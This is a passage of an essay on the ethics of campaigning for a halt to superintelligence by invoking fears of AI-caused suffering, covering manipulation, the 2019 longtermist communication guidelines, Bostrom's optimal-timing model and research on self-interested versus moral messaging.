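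Campaigners are mostly not in the interrogator's position. Irving, the interrogator, knows that the bomb exists, and Tonya planted it. Campaigners speak to people who have done nothing wrong, about a danger whose size experts dispute. They could instead warn people directly about extinction, as ControlAI did in Britain, which is honest and has a good record. If Irving could get Tonya to talk without manipulating her, he would have a strong moral reason to do that instead. He also has to fool only one person for a few hours, while a campaign would have to fool thousands of people for years, with AI companies looking for its mistakes.

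Sarah Buss is less critical of manipulation, arguing that it usually leaves people to make their own choices and that it is common and often harmless, for instance in courtship. That is fair about courtship, but a legislator's choice binds millions of others who took no part in the conversation. More recently, Noggle has argued that manipulation is bad because it works by making people go wrong. Mistakes about suffering risks could do great harm. For example, a minister who came to overestimate the chance of torment under a foreign superintelligence might decide to build one first.

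### The comparison with health warnings

Instead of pleading ignorance of the odds, Clara could make a better defence by arguing that people are bad at feeling the difference between large harms and enormous ones, and that vivid description brings their feelings closer to the facts. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If the words "astronomical suffering" leave someone equally unmoved, a frightening description might correct a mistake. On the trickery view this wouldn't be manipulation, because fear would suit the situation better than indifference did.

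Arguments from fear of suffering can be compared to graphic health warnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. American courts have disagreed about such warnings. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the first set of picture warnings for cigarette packets, partly because it saw them as attempts to provoke emotion rather than inform. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that a later set was factual and uncontroversial.

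The case for showing smokers pictures of disease rests on evidence that Clara doesn't have. Smoking kills about half of the people who never quit, doctors have photographed the diseases it causes, and quitting avoids much of the danger. There is no comparable record of a superintelligence tormenting people, so Clara has to invent the details. Each detail she adds makes the story more gripping but less likely to come true exactly as she tells it.

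People can overestimate a danger even when the evidence is good. In a 1985 survey, the economist Kip Viscusi found that Americans on average expected 43 of every 100 smokers to get lung cancer. He put the true figure at between 5 and 10. The error probably did little harm, because smoking kills in many other ways and people were right to be very afraid of it. Overestimating the chance of torment by a similar factor could do more harm, because it could reverse the leader's decision.

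The defence also conflates the severity of suffering with its scale. A story about one prisoner in endless pain can help people understand the pain, but it won't help them imagine ten billion prisoners, and it might even make the numbers harder to take in. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave more money after reading about one hungry girl in Mali than after reading statistics about hunger, and that adding the statistics to her story reduced what they gave. So vivid description seems a legitimate way to convey severity, if the speaker is just as clear about likelihood, but a poor way to overcome people's insensitivity to scale.

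### Recruiting people by any argument that works

Some campaigners may not mind which argument persuades people to support a halt. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, criticized this attitude in a 2022 discussion about sending more people to warn AI researchers of the danger. He thought few people could make the case well, but that clearly flawed arguments might still convince some researchers that AI was risky. Wide outreach might then slow AI down only by creating "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs". He guessed that this would do more harm than good overall.

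Shah's objection was largely practical. People with incorrect beliefs about a danger will favour useless solutions to it. If they decide that AI is dangerous because it makes mistakes, they may agree to keep it away from nuclear weapons but ignore the general-purpose models that worry safety researchers, because nobody is using those models for anything so dangerous. He accepted that a vague sense of danger could create political pressure and make people more willing to pay for safety. He also thought a few skilled people could do this kind of outreach well, but that hundreds couldn't.

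The same problem could affect a campaign about suffering. Someone who supports a halt out of fear of a hateful AI may lose interest when a company demonstrates a friendly one, or may be satisfied with a law against cruel AI. If a halt has to last for decades, it will need supporters whose reasons still hold after such developments.

One reply to Shah is that people can reach a sound conclusion without understanding the technology. They can see that experts disagree about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, and that an unnecessary delay would do far less harm than extinction. This argument is simple and honest, although people waiting for a cure for a fatal disease will reasonably object that they could die during the delay.

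An organiser at PauseAI tried recruiting people over issues other than extinction, expecting them to accept the main argument later, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of about 80,000 people, but nobody responded. Its media campaigns about copyright drew little attention. After about a year of thought, the organiser gave up this approach and concluded that everything the group did should put the threat of extinction first. When PauseAI protested in 2025 that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, its signs, speeches and comic sketch all brought up extinction.

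The organiser doesn't seem to have thought the old strategy was dishonest, but found it harder than expected and thought success would have pointed the movement in the wrong direction. One unresponsive Facebook group is weak evidence, and the campaigns of 2026 showed that concerns about jobs and data centers can mobilise far more people than PauseAI has. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ordinary worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance are connected to fears of humanity gradually losing control. It cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a lower net favourability than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

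A campaign can welcome people with these worries without deceiving anyone. A truck driver who fears for his job has his own reason to support it, and the campaign can work with him while saying openly that its reason is different. The same is true of animal welfare groups that already worry about cruel uses of AI. But a campaigner who stirs up anger about AI's water use while considering it trivial fails Dowding's test. A legislator who supports a halt because Ben led her to expect torment also differs from the truck driver, because she now holds a belief that Ben himself doesn't share.

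### The 2019 guidelines

In 2019, people who disagreed about the value of the future tried to agree on how to write about it. Most were longtermists, who think improving the very long-term future is among the most important things anyone can do. Many wanted above all to prevent extinction. Others held suffering-focused views, and several of these worked at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), whose research arm became the Center on Long-Term Risk. They produced two documents, which neither side published at first.

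Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, addressed the organisations that mostly wrote about extinction. Nick Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. The guidelines had the endorsement of Open Philanthropy, MIRI and 80,000 Hours, and of philosophers including Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. They asked writers to:

- acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity avoids extinction;
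- point out when an argument assumes that future lives will be good on average, or that it matters a great deal whether flourishing future generations exist;
- discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms, if they felt comfortable doing so and their audience was open to unusual ideas;
- mention ideas that discourage extremism, such as uncertainty about which moral theory is right.

If cooperation and truth conflicted, Beckstead wanted writers to side with truth. He didn't want them to treat ideas as more plausible than they thought they were, or to support proposals they found unpromising. Under these rules, Anna could write what she believes, but Ben couldn't make his argument if it depended on exaggerating the chance of torment.

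Beckstead also said that anyone who carried out or advocated serious, plainly wrongful violence in the name of doing good was unwelcome in effective altruism, the movement to which these groups belonged. That rule doesn't cover nonviolent wrongs, such as a charity director lying to donors, but Beckstead also listed certain forms of deception and manipulation among the things almost everyone knows to be wrong.

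EAF wrote the companion document for people with suffering-focused views. Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked for EAF's research arm, quotes a September 2019 version that covered all public communication, from personal blogs to scholarly papers. In it, EAF recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. It advised writers who still wanted to discuss that question to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments. EAF said it was worried that people with a certain set of beliefs, including that the future will probably contain more bad than good, were especially likely to do harm.

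Knutsson considers this one-sided. In his view, the two documents discouraged people from defending a pessimistic view of the future and encouraged them to cite work opposing it, including Beckstead's own dissertation, without readers knowing about the arrangement. After a journal accepted Knutsson's paper on an argument about world destruction, an EAF director asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson said no, and the director didn't pursue it.

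Knutsson was also troubled by a $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy awarded EAF in July 2019, the same month EAF showed him both documents. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. An EAF manager gave Knutsson the impression that it might not have gone ahead without the guidelines. When he asked both organisations whether the grant came with conditions, Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant, and EAF declined to answer. The timing and Beckstead's involvement are good reasons to ask questions, but they don't show that Open Philanthropy paid for silence. Knutsson says he doesn't have conclusive evidence for everything he raises, and he doesn't accuse anyone at EAF of malice.

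Knutsson doubts that fear of violence fully explains the guidelines. The pessimist's view can seem to justify destroying the world to end suffering, but classical utilitarianism can also seem to justify killing everyone if enough happier beings would replace them. Knutsson says that Beckstead and several of the endorsers had promoted views of that kind. He thinks it more likely that they had several motives, including a worry specifically about killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future. He also suggests that Beckstead may have wanted to spread his own ethical views and suppress competing ones.

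EAF later published its guidelines and defended them on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argued that people following either document would represent their own views honestly while mentioning moral uncertainty and arguments that mattered to others. It also expected balanced writing to persuade more people. EAF said that most of the people it had consulted supported the guidelines, and it promised to review them at the end of the year. In a message to Knutsson that summer, the EAF director had called the arrangement a win for both sides, because suffering would get more consideration in widely read works, including Ord's forthcoming book.

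A commenter on the forum described the imbalance more precisely. People who feared extinction had to mention dangers their own values already gave them reason to care about, whereas people with suffering-focused views had to present arguments against their own values. After hearing EAF's explanation, the commenter still saw a difference but accepted that the exchange might be fair.

Knutsson seems right about the imbalance, since Beckstead mostly asked writers to add information, while EAF asked them to leave some out, which could include the belief that explained why they were writing. A pessimist who discusses only practical measures lets readers assume that the writer is more hopeful, which is similar to what Ben does. The worry that bleak claims about the future might encourage someone violent was reasonable, and it can justify careful wording. It is a weaker reason for keeping the guidelines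 private, because readers who know about such rules can allow for them. A campaign for a halt that had its own rule about when to mention suffering could avoid much of this criticism by publishing the rule and the names of its funders from the start.

### Anxious readers

Even an honest warning about torment can hurt the people who hear it. One online forum member wrote that learning about s-risks had turned their life upside down and that they had been stuck on the subject for more than a month. They had concluded that even a one-in-a-billion chance was worth worrying about because the suffering would be so terrible. Miller's wager likewise multiplies a small probability by a vast harm. An anxious reader with no power to halt anything may accept the argument completely, while a company's chief executive can dismiss it.

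One reply suggested taking breaks from the subject and pointed out that anxiety makes careful thinking harder. Another person thought good outcomes were far more likely than endless torture and offered to talk by phone. A single post doesn't show how common this distress is, and people who are already anxious may be more likely to seek out frightening subjects. But a campaign that reached millions would reach many vulnerable people.

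Smokers can respond to a frightening picture by quitting, but few people who see a frightening advertisement about superintelligence can do much about it. Campaigners therefore have good reason to keep detailed descriptions of torment out of advertisements and social media posts, which reach people who never asked to see them. They can save the subject for briefings with people who have agreed to discuss it and have some power to act. They should also avoid telling people in the audience that they will probably be tortured themselves, because there is no good evidence for this and it will distress the most fearful people most. Anyone who finds the subject taking over their life should step away from it and talk to a doctor or someone they trust.

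## What goes wrong when the appeal is to self-interest?

Campaigners like appeals to self-interest because they may persuade even a leader who cares nothing for strangers but dreads being tortured. In *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, Miller wants leaders to picture their children suffering under a cruel AI and remembering their parents as the people who built it. If a few people decide how fast AI develops, frightening them looks easier than changing the values of millions.

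But superintelligence might also stop these same people from dying, which gives them a selfish reason to build it. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Sam Altman has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that hopes to add ten years to healthy human life. A campaigner who tells such people to think of their own future may persuade them to build superintelligence.

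### A patient who needs AI

Miller has this conflict himself. He had his stroke at 57, and he now lives with constant low-level pain and impaired movement on his right side. The stroke was caused by a cavernoma, a cluster of fragile blood vessels deep in his brain, where surgery is extremely risky. Radiation might make another stroke less likely after several years, or it might do nothing. Without treatment, his risk of another stroke is a few percent a year.

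Miller's doctors disagreed, and he chose to wait because of his expectations about AI. He reasoned that a risky treatment isn't worth having if AI is going to kill everyone soon, and that if AI speeds up medicine instead, a surgical robot might be able to reach the cavernoma safely within a few years. Meanwhile, he gives AI his medical history and asks it to assess therapies, diets and exercises.

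A halt would remove part of the reason for that choice. If the yearly risk is 3%, Miller's chance of another stroke within ten years is about 26%, and without superintelligence he might wait much longer for the robot. A halt like the one MIRI has drafted would leave him today's AI and ordinary medical research, but a purely selfish man with his illness could still reasonably want AI companies to hurry. Miller opposes them anyway, which shows that people can campaign against their own medical interests. He is unusual, though, and a president with the same diagnosis might decide differently.

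### Bostrom's calculation

The most detailed case for hurrying is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), by a philosopher who did much to make people worry about extinction. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 620 million would die during a ten-year halt, although superintelligence could not have saved all of them.

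His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

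$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

so *x* can be as high as about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. His formula then gives a wait of about nine years, when the risk would be 32%. Another year of research would raise the chance of success from 68% to just under 70%, a relative gain of about 2.3%, but one person in 40 (2.5%) would die during that year. Waiting any longer would therefore leave people now alive worse off on average.

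The answer depends heavily on whose interests count. The first three rows below use Bostrom's formula with different life expectancies. The last row applies the same reasoning to humanity's survival, assuming a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

| Whose interests count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person with 8 years left | None | 50% |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 9 years | 32% |
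| A young adult with 60 years left | 15 years | 23% |
| Humanity as a whole | 64 years | 2% |

An elderly leader who cared only about himself would launch at once. If he cared about a grandchild's survival, he would wait longer, which supports Miller's idea of talking about leaders' families. Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out across the population, because young people also love their parents and grandparents. That won't hold for a 75-year-old leader whose parents are dead. But even the grandchild in the table would accept a 23% chance that everyone dies.

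In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should accept worse odds. As a result, better safety techniques may not make the world safer. In the table, a discovery that cut the risk from 50% to 32% overnight would lead the average person to launch nine years sooner, at the same risk they would have accepted without the discovery.

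In Bostrom's analysis, people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future or value each extra year of life less than the one before. The prospect of a much better life after superintelligence usually favours launching sooner. Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor also favours an earlier launch, because they have the least to lose. In most versions of the analysis, the best delay is short unless the starting risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

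His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because he expects researchers to learn most from studying the actual system. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time at that stage and let inspectors check compliance. A prohibition that begins now would instead stop developers before they had such a system.

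Bostrom's models treat failure as death and leave out lasting torment, the outcome Miller wants leaders to think about. Suppose a launch today carries a 40% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of torment lasting 1,400 years. Launching still comes out ahead of never launching unless a year of torment is more than 56 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. If the chance of torment is 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 570 times. An extended life is worth 35 ordinary old ages here, compared with only five in the leader's wager, so it takes a worse threat to outweigh it. Many people would say a year of torment is more than 56 times as bad as an ordinary year is good, but a leader who hopes to live for centuries may be less sure.

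Miller's argument from quantum immortality is another appeal to self-interest. Most people who have considered the idea reject it, because even if you survive in some branches of a multiverse, nothing guarantees that your experience continues there after you die in the others. A sensible person would weigh every branch by its probability, including those in which you die.

### Objections to hurrying

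The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for years, found Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects most to its focus on people alive today, since Bostrom's earlier work made him famous for caring about the enormous number who might live later. Bostrom says he has left future generations for another paper, and adds in a note above the online version that he may never write it. Häggström calls the disclaimer a kind of deniability clause, and thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

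Bostrom calls surgery the right analogy without adding that this depends on ignoring everyone who isn't born yet. Philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies without endorsing it, and the paper's subtitle does mention "existing people", but readers can easily lose sight of that qualification. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*), his heading ended "so we should go for it".

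Counting only people now alive has strange results. If an earlier generation had been offered a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, the simple model would have favoured the gamble, and we would probably not exist. Bostrom also notes that the probability of doom can be read as the expected share of people who die. The model therefore treats a 96% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 96% of people for certain so the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would agree to the second option, yet the first is worse for anyone who wants humanity to continue. Bostrom says only that life expectancy would rise, though, and he denies that his models imply any particular policy.

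Häggström also doubts that people want what the models assume. He thinks most ordinary people would find it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does allow for people caring less about each additional year. He uses a standard measure of how quickly extra years lose value, which he sets at 0.26 based on health economics. In his simplest model, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. A value of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. Nobody has lived even 200 years, so we can't learn much from studies of ordinary patients about what a year of life is worth after the first 1,200.

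Another weakness is that people might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a far longer wait. If everyone became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years. He models what would happen if death rates fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is. This may be the best argument for patience to offer a selfish leader, who could fund research on ageing during a halt.

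Häggström's last objection is about consent. He thinks the agreement of a solid majority of people on Earth is a reasonable minimum before a company builds superintelligence. He would not require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a ban. A dying patient could reply that nobody asked for her consent to a halt. That is a real drawback, and campaigners should admit it. But a halt, unlike extinction, is reversible, because a later government can end it.

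### Victims a selfish leader can ignore

Self-interest gives a leader no reason to prevent most of the suffering that s-risk researchers worry about. Even if everyone alive today were among the 10^25 unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example, they would make up less than a quadrillionth of the victims. The rest would be animals, digital minds or people born long after the leader's death. A leader would have no selfish reason to object to a superintelligence that kept his family healthy for a thousand years while it ran trillions of miserable simulations.

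A leader who fears only for himself can also look for private protection. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of refuge from disaster. A bunker in New Zealand would be useless against a superintelligence, but it can still reassure its owner. People who fear that someone will torment a digital copy of them might protect themselves, but no one else, by refusing to let anyone preserve or scan their brains.

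Some listeners respond to the fear of a cruel rival by trying to control the AI themselves, which is the most dangerous form of protection. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the people trying to slow AI down have so far only sped it up. OpenAI's history partly supports this. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build human-level AI, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year, and the race they feared sped up.

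Some ways of making the danger personal would encourage this response. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, suggests describing suffering risks as a permanent and total victory for the listener's political enemies. People can certainly imagine that, and it is probably easier to believe than endless torture. But for a senator who fears a permanent victory for China, a permanent victory for the United States is an obvious alternative to a halt.

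### Do selfish reasons crowd out moral ones?

Appealing to both self-interest and conscience lets each listener respond to whichever matters more, but it works badly if thinking about personal gain makes people care less about everyone else. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a possible site in Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste facility. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation. The offer seems to have made residents see the facility as a bad deal rather than a civic duty.

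Experiments on messages are a closer comparison than experiments on payments, because fear of torture isn't a payment. Evans, Maio and colleagues (2013), in *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour*, gave people information about car-sharing and then measured whether they recycled. People who read about the environmental benefits recycled more than a control group. People who read that car-sharing saves money did not, and in a second experiment neither did people who read about both benefits. Adding the selfish reason appears to have cancelled the moral reason's effect on recycling. According to Cardiff University's summary, the benefit may spread to other behaviour only when people are given environmental reasons alone.

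*Cost or Carbon?*, a research summary from NAAEE, an association of environmental educators, describes a similar pattern for energy use. People who saw their consumption in terms of carbon dioxide were more likely to think of climate change as a reason to save energy. Those who made that connection also did more for the environment in other ways than people who saw costs or kilowatt-hours. Bolderdijk, Steg and colleagues (2013) suggest in *Comparing the effectiveness of monetary versus moral motives in environmental campaigning* that this may be because people would rather think of themselves as green than greedy.

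Research from the pandemic is more encouraging for campaigners who want to use both reasons. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021), in *Don't get it or don't spread it*, compared messages about protecting oneself from COVID-19, protecting the public, or both, in studies with 6,850 Americans. In mid-March 2020, the public message made people more willing to take precautions than the personal one, and adding the personal message to it had no detectable benefit. By late April, all three worked about equally well. A Japanese replication, *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention*, also found that the personal and public messages can be equally effective.

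These results are consistent if selfish reasons do little harm to the behaviour a message asks for but stop people from doing more than that. Jordan and colleagues measured the COVID-19 precautions their messages were about, while Evans and colleagues measured recycling after a message about cars. A leader who feared for his family might therefore support a halt as firmly as anyone, but take no interest in a rule against mistreating digital minds or in what happens to animals once the halt ends. This is a guess, since none of these experiments involved AI or powerful people, but it suggests that campaigners who care about all sentient beings should give the moral reason first and mention personal danger only briefly.

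In the American pandemic studies, too, people's willingness to take precautions depended more on how much they thought the virus threatened the public than on how much they thought it threatened them personally. Campaigners who assume that everyone is selfish may be neglecting their more persuasive argument, which is the danger to the public.

### When fear and conscience agree

Selfish and moral reasons often support the same action, and arms control is the usual example. Around 1960, researchers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found that they contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests. Mothers campaigned against testing because they feared for their own children. When President Kennedy presented a test ban treaty to Americans in 1963, he appealed to the same fear, but he also spoke of babies who would be born long after his listeners had died. Americans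 could support the treaty without deciding whether their reasons were selfish or moral.

The treaty also shows where the agreement ends. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which prevented most of the fallout. The Americans and Soviets then moved their tests underground and kept building weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Parents no longer had to worry about strontium in their children's milk, so the campaign lost much of its force, although the danger of nuclear war remained.

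An agreement on superintelligence based on self-interest could fail to prevent suffering that doesn't affect the people who make it. Governments might ban any AI that could harm their own citizens but leave companies free to create digital minds that suffer. Or they might halt development only until a superintelligence could reliably protect its owners. A selfish leader would have no reason to object to either plan.

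For now, self-interest and concern for others are mostly reasons to support the same policy, a halt to building superintelligence. Nobody knows how to build one that would spare only its owners, so a halt would protect a leader's children along with everybody else's. Self-interest will become a weaker reason for a halt as safety research succeeds, because a company that could trust its AI to obey would have less to fear from it and as much to gain. Campaigners who rely on self-interest could lose their most powerful supporters just when a superintelligence becomes safe for the people who control it but remains dangerous for everyone else.

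### The advocates' own interests

People who warn about suffering have interests too. A frightening story brings a campaign group attention and members, and a researcher who studies s-risks will find it easier to raise money if those risks seem urgent. Donors' tastes can also push the other way, since some rich founders prefer hopeful projects. The 2019 grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation, about which questions remain unanswered, may have discouraged bleak writing. AI companies have far more at stake, as Anthropic's $81 billion share sale shows. Even Häggström, who is 58, has a personal interest in caution, because he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

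None of this shows that anyone is wrong. A life insurance company profits from warning its customers about smoking, because it makes more money when they live longer, but smoking does kill people. A sacrifice doesn't prove that someone is right, either. Miller might get a safer operation if AI companies ignored him, which makes it hard to call him selfish, but his argument about leaders would be just as good if he were healthy.

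Motives matter more when listeners have to take somebody's word for something. Anyone who distrusts Bostrom can put different numbers into his formula, but an expert's hunch about the chance of lasting torment, which can decide the leader's wager, can't be reworked that way. It is therefore sensible to ask who pays the expert and whether people with opposite interests agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises money to prevent the worst outcomes, so it would gain by making them sound likely. That makes it easier to believe when it says they are much less likely than extinction.
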